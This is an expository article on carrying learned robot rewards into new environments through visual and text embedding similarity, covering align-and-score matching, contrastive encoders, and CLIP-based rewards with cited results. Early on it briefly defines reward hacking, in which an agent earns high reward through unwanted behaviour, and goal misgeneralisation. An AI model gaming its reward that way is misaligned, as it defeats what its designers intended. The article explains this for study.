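# Using visual and language similarity to carry learned rewards into new environments

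## Why a learned reward needs a measure of similarity

A learned reward is a function that scores how well a situation, or a stretch of behaviour, serves what a person wants. Engineers fit the function to examples of what the person does or prefers, then use it to train or steer robots and other automated agents. Scoring becomes difficult when the agent encounters things that were not in the examples. A robot that watched someone pack a paintbrush has no direct evidence about modelling clay, but it still has to give the clay a score. One common method uses a neural network to compare images or descriptions, finds the familiar thing most similar to the new one, and reuses its score. This works only to the extent that the person wants similar things from objects that look alike or have similar descriptions.

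### States, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. A state describes the world at one moment. For a robot arm, the state consists of the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table. A trajectory is a sequence of states together with the actions that lead from one to the next. The reward function, R, gives each state a number, and the reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers over its states. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that produces trajectories with a high total reward.

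The environment determines which states exist and how actions change them, but somebody has to supply the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose designers wrote a reward by hand that combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. A badly written reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns high scores through behaviour that nobody wanted. For many everyday tasks, such as packing a bag for an art class, nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. Researchers therefore fit the reward to human input, most often demonstrations or comparisons.

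With demonstrations, the person performs the task and the fitting procedure searches for a reward under which the demonstrated trajectories come out better than the alternatives. This is inverse reinforcement learning. A standard version assumes that people produce a trajectory with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

p(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

Z is the total of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to one. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, so the person may make mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward. Fitting adjusts the parameters of R until the observed demonstrations are as probable as possible. Yu and colleagues note that the problem has no unique answer, because several rewards can explain the same behaviour. The exponential assumption helps to choose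 among them, but it doesn't add evidence that is missing from the demonstrations.

A robot could also copy the demonstrations without learning a reward. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), explain that copying transfers poorly to new environments because the policy cannot imitate behaviour missing from the demonstrations, and its errors compound once it drifts away from them. A reward should transfer better, since it is meant to capture why the behaviour was desirable, but they add that fully specifying the reward takes very large amounts of data.

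With comparisons, the person looks at two trajectories, A and B, and picks one. The usual formula for turning choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts that the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if the two rewards are equal, it predicts an even split. Fitting adjusts R to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten to every trajectory's reward doesn't change them. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that each answer carries at most one bit of information. An answer therefore leaves a lot undetermined, including which feature of the preferred trajectory the person cared about.

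### Two failures in a new environment

A training state is one the system saw while the reward was being learned, and a test state is one it meets later, in a new environment. When the two come from different ranges of situations, statisticians call this distribution shift. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a paper on robot arms that handle unfamiliar objects, distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail under distribution shift.

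A learned reward can capture the wrong lesson from demonstrations. Suppose a person repeatedly shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup at a safe distance from a laptop. The person means to teach it to keep liquids away from things that water can damage, but "avoid laptops" fits every demonstration equally well. The two lessons call for different behavior only when the robot carries a dry stapler past the laptop, or a full glass past a camera.

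Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, measured a failure of this kind in simulation. Their robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and for each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. They then swapped the colours. The accuracy with which a reward based on camera images predicted the preferred trajectory fell from 0.833 to 0.167 in the picking task and from 1.000 to 0.053 in the pulling task. Guessing would have scored 0.5, so in both tasks the reward usually ranked the wrong trajectory higher, as one would expect if it had learned colour instead of size. Accuracy in the pushing and placing tasks ended nearer to chance, at 0.610 and 0.460.

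Testing a learned reward on new comparisons from the same source can miss the fault. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a reward to more than 52,000 comparisons of a simulated robot arm bringing a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front. The reward learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so its score kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. It was still right on 97.6% of new comparisons from the same source. A robot trained on it fed the patient successfully in about 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The gap was larger in a simpler reaching task, where the learned reward was right on 96.6% of comparisons but led to a 10% success rate,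 compared with 83% for the true reward.

In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward was wrong before the agent began to learn from it. They distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent receives the correct reward throughout training but learns to pursue something else.

The other failure can occur even when a reward has learned the right lesson. A reward fitted to demonstrations with a paintbrush may rank every paintbrush trajectory correctly and still give arbitrary values to modelling clay, because the fitting did not constrain its output there. Some of the clearest evidence comes from language models, where a reward scores pieces of text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data. They diverged even more when their pretraining had started from different random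 seeds. The seed would have had little effect if the human preference labels had determined the scores on unfamiliar data.

Matching new objects to old ones prevents arbitrary values, because the reward only has to score objects it was fitted to. The effect is less predictable when the reward has learned a wrong lesson. If the system treats a camera as a laptop, a reward that learned "avoid laptops" will protect the camera as well, which is what the person wanted. But the same reward will still send the robot on a pointless detour when it carries the stapler.

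### Embeddings, cosine similarity and kernels

The idea that resemblance is evidence is much older than robot learning. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call it a basic similarity assumption: inputs that are close together probably have similar values, so the training points near a new point are informative about it. A function that takes two inputs and returns a number is a kernel, and in this setting a higher number means that the two are more alike. A widely used kernel is the squared exponential,

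k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length-scale that the designer chooses or fits. Two identical inputs score 1. At a distance of one length-scale the score is 0.61, and at three it is about 0.01. The length-scale therefore fixes how far a piece of evidence reaches.

Bıyık and colleagues used a variant of this kernel to learn which targets a person wanted a robot to hit in a version of mini-golf. They described each shot by its speed and angle. Shots with nearly the same speed and angle received nearly the same reward, even if the person had never judged them. This assumption is safe in that game because the designers chose the two features that decide where the ball goes, but a photograph of a cluttered table has no such predefined features.

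Encoders provide this measure of similarity. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the idea with a simple version that describes a word by counting how often other words occur near it. In the book's counts from Wikipedia, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. The same three counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital", and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information". Modern encoders instead learn their numbers from large collections of text or images, and a single number in the list usually has no meaning a person could name.

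The standard way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the two lengths, so only direction matters. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the three counts above, "digital" and "information" have a cosine of 0.996, although the numbers for "information" are about twice as large. "Cherry" and "information" have a cosine of 0.018.

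Cosine similarity between embeddings of this kind measures surface similarity, which is how alike things are in appearance or in how people describe them, regardless of what anyone wants to do with them. The encoder's training data and method determine which items end up close together.

### Align-and-score

A kernel and a learned reward are enough to score a new state. Write s' for a test state, s for a training state and K for the kernel. The method first looks up the training state most similar to the new one:

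f(s') = the training state s for which K(s, s') is largest

It then gives the new state the reward of its match:

new reward of s' = R(f(s'))

Amin and colleagues call this procedure align-and-score and compare several choices of K in tasks such as packing art supplies and storing valuables. R stays fixed after training, so generalisation depends entirely on f. In their version, the matching replaces only the identity of the objects and keeps the robot's position. R therefore scores a trajectory in which the arm carries clay to a bag as if the arm were carrying a paintbrush along the same path.

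The rule as written always returns a match, even for an unrelated object such as a set of car keys, so a working system also needs a minimum similarity score. If the best match scores below this threshold, the system treats the new object as a distractor, meaning something irrelevant to the task.

In this invented example, each object has three features with values of 1 or 0: whether it has a long handle, whether it has bristles and whether people use it for art. A real embedding would have hundreds of unlabeled entries. The person has demonstrated packing a paintbrush, and the learned reward is 1 for a packed paintbrush and 0 for a packed distractor. The threshold is 0.7.

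| Object | Long handle | Bristles | Used for art | Cosine with paintbrush | Reward for packing | Wanted for art class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintbrush | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| Toothbrush | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 | No |
| Modelling clay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | Yes |

The toothbrush shares two features with the paintbrush, so the numerator of their cosine similarity is 2. The paintbrush vector has length √3 and the toothbrush vector has length √2, which gives a similarity of 2 / √6, or about 0.82. The clay shares one feature with the paintbrush and its vector has length 1, so its similarity is 1 / √3, or about 0.58. The toothbrush is more similar, so the robot packs it and leaves the clay on the table.

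The toothbrush is a false match: the system treats it as equivalent to a training state the person wanted, although the person does not want the toothbrush. The clay is a missed match: the person wants it, but the system ignores it because it does not resemble anything in the demonstrations closely enough. Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors, because any value low enough to admit the clay also admits the toothbrush. The reward learned for the paintbrush is correct, and so are the cosines. The errors occur because the similarity measure gives handles and bristles as much weight as use in art.

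### Three uses of similarity

Embeddings enter reward learning in other ways besides matching, and evidence about one use does not automatically hold for another.

Some systems use similarity to score closeness to a goal. The person supplies a picture or a description of the finished task, g, and the reward depends on how near the current state is to it. The plainest goal reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, which teaches the agent nothing until it first succeeds. Yu and colleagues describe the usual replacement:

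R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here φ and ψ are functions that map the state and the goal into the same space, and d is a distance in that space. Many systems use straight-line distance, and others use cosine similarity. The agent maximises this similarity directly, with no separately learned reward, so anything that changes the embedding, such as a change in lighting, can change the reward.

Other systems feed an embedding into a reward that they then train on human judgements. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) motivates this with a robot that carries a mug of coffee. Its owner sometimes wants the mug far from the laptop in case it spills, but on days when it holds only an espresso, the owner wants it close to the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear. Both rewards depend on the distance to the laptop, with opposite signs, so they can share one embedding that records this distance,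 with a separate small function on top for each reward.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design on a large scale. It starts from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text together, and trains small networks that use its internal embeddings to estimate how far a robot has progressed in a task, whether it has succeeded, and which of two videos shows the better attempt. The training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Part of the motivation is that smaller models built for a single task tend to overfit to the visual and semantic features of their domain.

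Unlike plain cosine matching, a trained reward can learn from a few comparisons involving toothbrushes to ignore handles and bristles and score objects by their use in art. But it cannot recover information that the encoder left out. If the embedding in the example recorded only handles and bristles, modelling clay and a set of car keys would both be encoded as (0, 0), and any reward built on that embedding would give them the same score.

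## Similarity of appearance: image embeddings

Robot engineers usually download an image encoder that someone else trained on general photographs or videos. The training method determines which images get similar embeddings, and whoever chose it did not know what the robot would be asked to do.

### How training brings two pictures together

Some encoders learn from labels. People sort photographs into categories, and the network learns to predict the category. Self-supervised encoders learn from the pictures alone. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used method of this kind called SimCLR. Each round of training has four steps:

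1. Take a batch of pictures and make two altered copies of each, by cropping out a random part and enlarging it, distorting the colours and blurring the result.
2. Turn every copy into an embedding, and pass it through a small extra network called a projection head.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each copy and all the others.
4. Adjust both networks so that the two copies of the same picture become more similar to each other than to copies of other pictures.

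The alterations can be drastic. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) lists settings in which a crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture and half of the copies are mirror images. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

The fourth step minimises a loss. For two copies i and j of the same picture, it is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(i, j) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(i, k) / τ) ]

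The sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner for i out of the whole batch. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with similarity in place of reward. If τ is 0.5, the true partner has a cosine of 0.9 with i, and two other copies have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the probability is about 0.67. If the partner's cosine were 0.5 instead, the probability would be 0.47, and the loss would nearly double. In a batch of 8,192 pictures, each copy has one partner and must be distinguished from 16,382 other copies.

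Training an encoder only to pull together the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture is not enough, because the encoder could do this perfectly by giving every picture the same embedding. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by also pushing the embeddings of different pictures apart. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures* (2021) describes another method, BYOL, in which one network learns to predict the output that a second network gives for a different altered copy of the same picture. BYOL does not push different pictures apart.

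Nothing in the loss refers to objects or their uses. If a batch contains two different paintbrushes, SimCLR pushes them apart just as it pushes a paintbrush away from a car. They may still end up fairly close, because paintbrushes share shapes that remain visible after cropping and recolouring. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tested how well the finished embeddings separate categories by training a simple classifier on them. The classifier named the right category for 76.5% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. This matched the accuracy of a standard network trained on labels from the start, although SimCLR needed a much wider network to do so.

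### The designer's choice of alterations

The alterations determine which differences the encoder learns to ignore. Two crops of one picture usually have similar colours, so when SimCLR used only cropping, the network could match them by colour and learn little about shape. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues raised the distortion from one eighth strength to full strength, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy in a short training run rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

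Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed this mathematically. They divide the factors behind a picture into content, which the alterations never change, and style, which the alterations may change. They prove that, under certain conditions, training recovers the content up to an invertible mapping, so the encoder may scramble the content but loses none of it. What counts as content depends entirely on the list of alterations. If the designer distorts colours, colour counts as style, even if someone wants a robot to use colour to pick only the ripe tomatoes.

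In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder with another contrastive method, MoCo, and then trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to tell which of four orientations a picture was in. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time. When they added random rotation to the alterations, the classifier's accuracy fell to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognising objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

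Guessing would have scored 25% on the rotation test, so the second encoder had kept some information about rotation. This fits the argument in *Feature Dropout* (2022) that designers sometimes alter features they don't want the encoder to ignore. For example, designers commonly turn some copies grey. They could make the encoder blind to colour by turning every picture grey beforehand, but they don't, because many tasks need colour, such as telling bird species apart. In practice the alterations seem to reduce a feature's influence without removing it.

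Xiao and colleagues address this by training several embeddings side by side, each sensitive to one alteration and unaffected by the others. This raised accuracy at identifying species of plants and animals from 36.2% to 46.1%. The embeddings that matter for a given task still have to be selected. In their tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples did this, but a robot that compares raw embeddings has no such training to rely on.

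### Rewards from a picture of the goal

Researchers used visual similarity as a reward before they had good encoders for it. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, described each picture with a histogram of oriented gradients, a hand-designed list of numbers that records the directions in which brightness changes in each small cell of the picture. The list captures outlines and leaves out colour and texture. The agent's reward was

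F = 1 / e^D

where D is the straight-line distance between the list for the current picture and the list for a picture of the goal. The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3.

In the video game Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, the goal picture was a black screen. The agent came close to the best possible score and beat an agent that earned a point for each brick, although that agent's learning rate probably needed tuning. The picture reward also did better than a hand-written one in Flappy Bird. In both games, this kind of agent receives some reward at every step it stays alive, so a high score could have come from survival alone. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi therefore looked at the screens with the highest and lowest rewards and found the ranking made sense.

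They also trained a simulated robot face to look happy or surprised from videos of people. Here they compared summaries of where and when movement occurred, which let them match a human face to a mechanical one. Learning settled on a stable policy for surprise but not for happiness. In both cases the robot made the characteristic movements, raising its eyebrows for surprise and stretching its mouth sideways for happiness.

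*Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) replaced the hand-designed comparison with a learned one, so the goal no longer had to look like the agent's world. One network embedded the agent's view, another embedded the goal, and the reward was the dot product of the two. Training raised the score of each matching pair until it exceeded the scores of mismatched pairs by a margin. In one task, the agent had to find a coloured room in a maze, and the goal was either a photograph of a hand signing the first letter of the colour or a recording of a spoken command converted into an image. In another, the agent had to play a tune on a piano from sheet music or a guitar recording.

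On 5,000 new pairs, the reward picked out the correct goal for 98% of the hand signs, 98.6% of the spoken commands, 90.4% of the guitar recordings and 88.8% of the sheet music. Yet an agent trained on the hand-sign reward performed well in only one of two test mazes. The reward gave moderate scores in the hallways, and Edwards, Sood and Isbell suggest that these false positives misled the agent, since it could keep collecting them without reaching the room. The retrieval test used pictures of goals, so it could not reveal this problem. The researchers recommend also including random states in the training data.

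### Learning what counts as the same task from human videos

A picture of the goal specifies where everything should end up, including things the person does not care about. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, tried to learn a comparison that ignores such details. Their system, DVD, takes two videos and estimates whether they show the same task. It embeds each video with a frozen encoder, whose parameters no longer change, and trains a small network to compare the embeddings. The training data combined robot demonstrations with clips from a collection of more than 220,000 videos of people doing everyday things with household objects.

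To give the robot a task, a person supplies one video of somebody doing it. The robot uses a second network to predict what it would see after various sequences of actions. DVD scores how similar each predicted video is to the supplied one, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

Chen, Nair and Finn changed the colours, the camera angle and the arrangement of objects in a simulated scene. Adding human videos to the training data raised success in the new scenes by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with training on robot videos alone. In a separate experiment, they kept the scene the same and tested three tasks that did not appear in DVD's training videos. Average success was 33% with robot videos alone, 44% when they added videos of six human tasks, 55% with nine and 46% with twelve. Random actions succeeded 20% of the time.

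On a real robot in an unfamiliar toy kitchen, the version with six human tasks closed a door in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 for the version without human videos. On an unseen task, pushing a tissue box to the left, it succeeded in 14 attempts, compared with 6. The versions with nine and twelve human tasks did worse than the one with six, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on that choice of tasks.

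In DVD, labels determine which clips count as similar, as alterations do in SimCLR. Two clips with the same label count as similar however different they look, which is why the reward could still work in a different kitchen. But labels such as "closing something" and "pushing something from left to right" name the action without specifying the object, so this training does not train DVD to distinguish a packed toothbrush from a packed paintbrush. Chen, Nair and Finn also tested DVD only on tasks that need no fine manipulation.

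### Distance as time to the goal

In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) trained an encoder called VIP on a large collection of unlabeled videos, filmed by people wearing cameras during ordinary tasks. Distance in the embedding is meant to reflect how long it takes to get from one picture to another.

Training treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and pulls the embedding of the first frame towards it. Training also requires that the distance from each frame to the goal be one step plus the slightly discounted distance from the next frame. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the ideal distances for frames one, two and three steps from the end are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. In a clip of a person reaching for a cup and lifting it, the distance to the goal should therefore shrink smoothly from beginning to end. Two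 frames that look quite different can be close in the embedding if people usually get from one to the other quickly.

The reward for a robot is the progress it makes in one step towards a goal picture g:

R = |φ(current picture) − φ(g)| − |φ(next picture) − φ(g)|

where φ is the frozen encoder. No part of the reward is trained on the robot's task.

Ma and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, such as opening a cupboard, each filmed from three angles. A planner tried out many sequences of actions and kept those with the highest reward. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% with a larger search. With several other encoders, a larger search often led to worse results. Their distances to the goal had many dips that did not correspond to progress, and a larger search was better at finding them. All the encoders had the same network design, so the difference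 came from their training methods and data.

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks. They trained the robot to copy the demonstrations, giving more weight to the steps that the reward scored highly. The table compares this method with plain copying, which weights all steps equally, and with the same method using R3M, an earlier encoder trained on the same videos with text descriptions added. Each result comes from ten attempts.

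| Task | VIP, weighted by its reward | VIP, plain copying | R3M, weighted by its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place a toy melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

The first two columns use the same embedding, so the gap between them is evidence that the distances themselves carried useful information about progress, even though VIP's training data contained no robots. But the result depends on the camera angle. In the simulated kitchen, VIP's reward correlated strongly with a hand-written one from at least one angle in 8 of the 12 tasks.

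### A reward trained on frozen features

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, object that visual similarity does not always indicate progress in a task. They train a reward on top of a frozen encoder, a small version of the recent self-supervised model DINOv3 with 21 million parameters. The encoder represents each image as a grid of embeddings, one per patch, which preserves information about where things are. A small network combines the grids from two cameras with an embedding of a written goal and outputs a score.

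The training data came from 24 simulated tasks in which the simulator can compute the true reward. The network learned to give the better moment in each pair a higher score, with a loss equivalent to fitting the Bradley–Terry model. On new trajectories from the same tasks, it ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. These figures use the best camera arrangement and wording for each task.

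Accuracy fell again for the largest differences in reward, although one might expect these to be easier. Krack and colleagues attribute this to moments that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, when an object slips out of the gripper, the task goes from solved to unsolved, but the picture hardly changes.

Rewording the written goal had almost no effect on accuracy, but changing the task reduced it sharply. Krack and colleagues trained the network to score opening a drawer, then tested it on closing one. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. They attribute much of the drop to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is nearly all-or-nothing, so it gives almost no signal in random movements. The ranking worsened less on expert trajectories, where Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that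 is 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.94 to 0.72. After training on simulated pictures of a robot picking up a cube, the network also produced a plausibly rising reward when a real robot did the task, but there was no true reward to compare it with.

Krack and colleagues then used the scores to train agents on eight of the familiar tasks. They kept a plain success signal as the main reward and added the change in the predicted score from one step to the next. This kind of addition provably leaves the best policy unchanged if the score depends only on the true state. A camera can miss part of the state, so the guarantee does not strictly apply here. Agents could solve most of the tasks only with this addition or with the simulator's own detailed reward, and they failed to assemble parts with any of the rewards.

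### Opposite views and near-identical embeddings

Some errors in raw embedding distance are systematic. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) tested an agent on photographs of toys on a turntable. The agent saw a toy car from one angle and had to reach a goal view by turning the table in 20-degree steps and moving the camera up or down. It compared views using embeddings from VGG16, an encoder trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. A second network predicted the embedding that each action would produce, and the agent always explored the option whose predicted embedding was nearest to the goal's.

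Averaged over many searches, the similarity peaked at the goal and again at the view 180 degrees away, where the agent sometimes stopped. VGG16's embedding reflected the rough shape of the car, which is similar from opposite sides, but not the finer details that tell the sides apart. In an embedding fitted to a single toy, distance grew almost steadily with the number of turns needed, so the false peak came from VGG16 rather than from the search.

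In Hlynsson's *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2021), the agent reached the goal view of an unfamiliar car within twice the minimum number of moves in 55.1% of trials, compared with 3.5% for random moves. Errors in the predicted embeddings caused some of the failures. With the best encoder trained specifically on toy cars, the agent succeeded in 63.0% of trials on the same car, a small improvement given how much results varied between training runs.

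In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for such confusions in CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. (The next section covers using CLIP to score a picture against a written goal.) They searched two large photograph collections for pairs with a cosine above 0.95 in CLIP's embedding but below 0.6 in that of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. These pairs differ in ways obvious to people, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 300 simple questions about such differences with 95.7% accuracy.

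Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including direction, number, position and viewpoint, and tested whether ten versions of CLIP and related models could match both pictures of a pair to the right captions. The original CLIP did so for 19.3% of pairs, the best version for 39.3%, and the largest, with about five billion parameters, for 33.3%. No version scored above 26.7% on direction. Larger models trained on more data were clearly better on only two types, colour and an object's condition.

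Tong and colleagues selected pairs that the original CLIP had already confused, so these percentages do not measure how often CLIP confuses ordinary pictures. They also searched only for pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates, not the reverse.

Later work has reduced the problem. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained CLIP encoders to capture more visual detail, and they clearly outperformed the originals in the same test. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) still uses the pairs to study why models that answer questions about pictures miss such differences. It also finds that CLIP's early layers mainly encode colours and simple patterns, the middle layers objects, and the late layers whole scenes, so the similarity of two pictures may depend on which layer an engineer uses.

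Two pictures can have a high cosine similarity even though their embeddings still record the difference between them. Suppose an encoder gives a left-facing dog the embedding (0.99, 0.14) and a right-facing dog (0.99, −0.14). Their cosine is 0.96, so align-and-score would treat the two as the same under any ordinary threshold. A reward trained on top of the embedding could multiply the second number by ten and ignore the first, which would give the dogs scores of 1.4 and −1.4. Learning such a reward requires examples in which the person's preference changes with the dog's direction. Krack and colleagues had more than 900 million pairs of moments that a simulator had already scored. A person who packs a bag a few times in front of a robot provides far less data, and matching by raw distance is attractive largely because it needs no further examples.

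## Similarity of wording: text and image-text embeddings

A system can also compare situations by comparing descriptions of them. If every demonstration has a caption, the system can embed the captions and match a description of a new state to the training state with the most similar caption. Some encoders place images and sentences in the same embedding space. A person can then describe a goal in words, and the agent can score its camera image by how closely it matches that description.

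### Shared words, shared contexts and shared meaning

The cosine similarity between two text embeddings combines three kinds of similarity into one number: the texts can contain the same words, contain words that people use in the same contexts, or mean the same thing.

The simplest text embedding only counts how often each word occurs. The instruction "pack the paintbrush" shares three words with its reversal, "do not pack the paintbrush", which gives a cosine similarity of 3 / √15, or about 0.77. It shares only "the" with the paraphrase "put the brush in my bag", which gives 1 / √18, or about 0.24. A system that matched instructions this way would treat the reversal as equivalent and ignore the paraphrase.

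Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace text embedding research back to methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn one fixed embedding for each word from the contexts it appears in. Averaging these word embeddings gives a sentence embedding. "Brush" and "paintbrush" occur near similar words, so the paraphrase is now closer to the instruction. But "open" and "closed" also get similar embeddings, because people use both about doors, drawers and shops. An average also ignores order, so "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" get exactly the same embedding.

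Modern encoders compute each word's numbers from the whole sentence, and they learn from pairs of texts that should be close. SimCSE passes a sentence through the network twice, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and treats the two results as a pair, much as SimCLR treats two crops of a photograph. Other encoders learn from pairs that people have rated as similar, pairs in which one sentence logically follows from the other, or search queries and the documents that answer them. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily place a question near its answer.

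Sun and colleagues argue that all these training pairs mostly reward shared wording and topics. They tested embeddings on seven datasets about implied meaning, such as a speaker's attitude or the political leaning of an article. Guessing gave an average accuracy of 44.8%, and a baseline that only counts words reached 62.2%. Eight encoders of the older, smaller type scored between 64.8% and 69.8%, and three built from large language models scored between 73.5% and 75.2%. The newer encoders capture something beyond vocabulary, but counting words is enough to achieve more than half of the best encoder's improvement over guessing.

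### CLIP as a reward

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. The encoders train together on a contrastive objective like SimCLR's, but each image is paired with its caption instead of another crop of the same image. After training, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of any image and any sentence measures roughly how well the sentence would serve as a caption.

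Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this number directly as a reward:

R(s) = cos(text embedding of the goal, image embedding of s)

The goal for a simulated robot learning to kneel was the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator drew a picture of each state, and the agent's reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the sentence. "Zero-shot" in the title means that CLIP had no further training for the task. Earlier researchers had mostly needed such training. Rocamonde and colleagues credit Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2022) with the first successful use of CLIP to reward a robot for following a written description, but that system used an image encoder retrained on a purpose-built robotics dataset.

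A picture's embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the floor and the lighting. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, in this case "a humanoid robot". Write g for the embedding of the goal sentence, b for the embedding of this baseline sentence and s for the embedding of the picture, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

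R = 1 − ½ |α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g|²

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If α is 0, the projection disappears and the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 equals 2 minus twice their cosine. If α is 1, only the position along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling" counts.

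An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows the effect. Suppose b is (1, 0, 0), the goal g is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the third number reflects an unusual background. An image of a kneeling robot in front of that background has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), and an image of a standing robot in front of a plain background has (1, 0, 0). Both images have a cosine of 0.80 with g, so they get the same plain reward. With α at 0.5, the kneeling robot scores 0.95 and the standing robot still scores 0.80.

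The line between two sentences may not capture everything that matters about the goal, so full projection can discard useful information. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme.

### The humanoid study

The researchers first tried the reward on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. Agents learned to balance the pole but could not learn the hill task with its usual line drawing. When the researchers drew the car and the mountain with realistic textures, agents succeeded every time for most values of α. The line drawing probably failed because it did not resemble the photographs and ordinary pictures CLIP had learned from.

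The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, each described in one sentence. The agents trained on the uncorrected cosine similarity. For each pose, the researchers took the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs and recorded 100 episodes. One author watched them and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

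The simulated humanoid succeeded in all 100 episodes at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. "Hands on hips" succeeded in 64%. "Arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" never succeeded, and rewording the sentences or adjusting the training brought no major improvement. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that a humanoid with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is simply standing, and that CLIP could not tell the difference. They attribute the failure on one leg to the humanoid's round feet, which may make balancing on one of them impossible whatever the reward.

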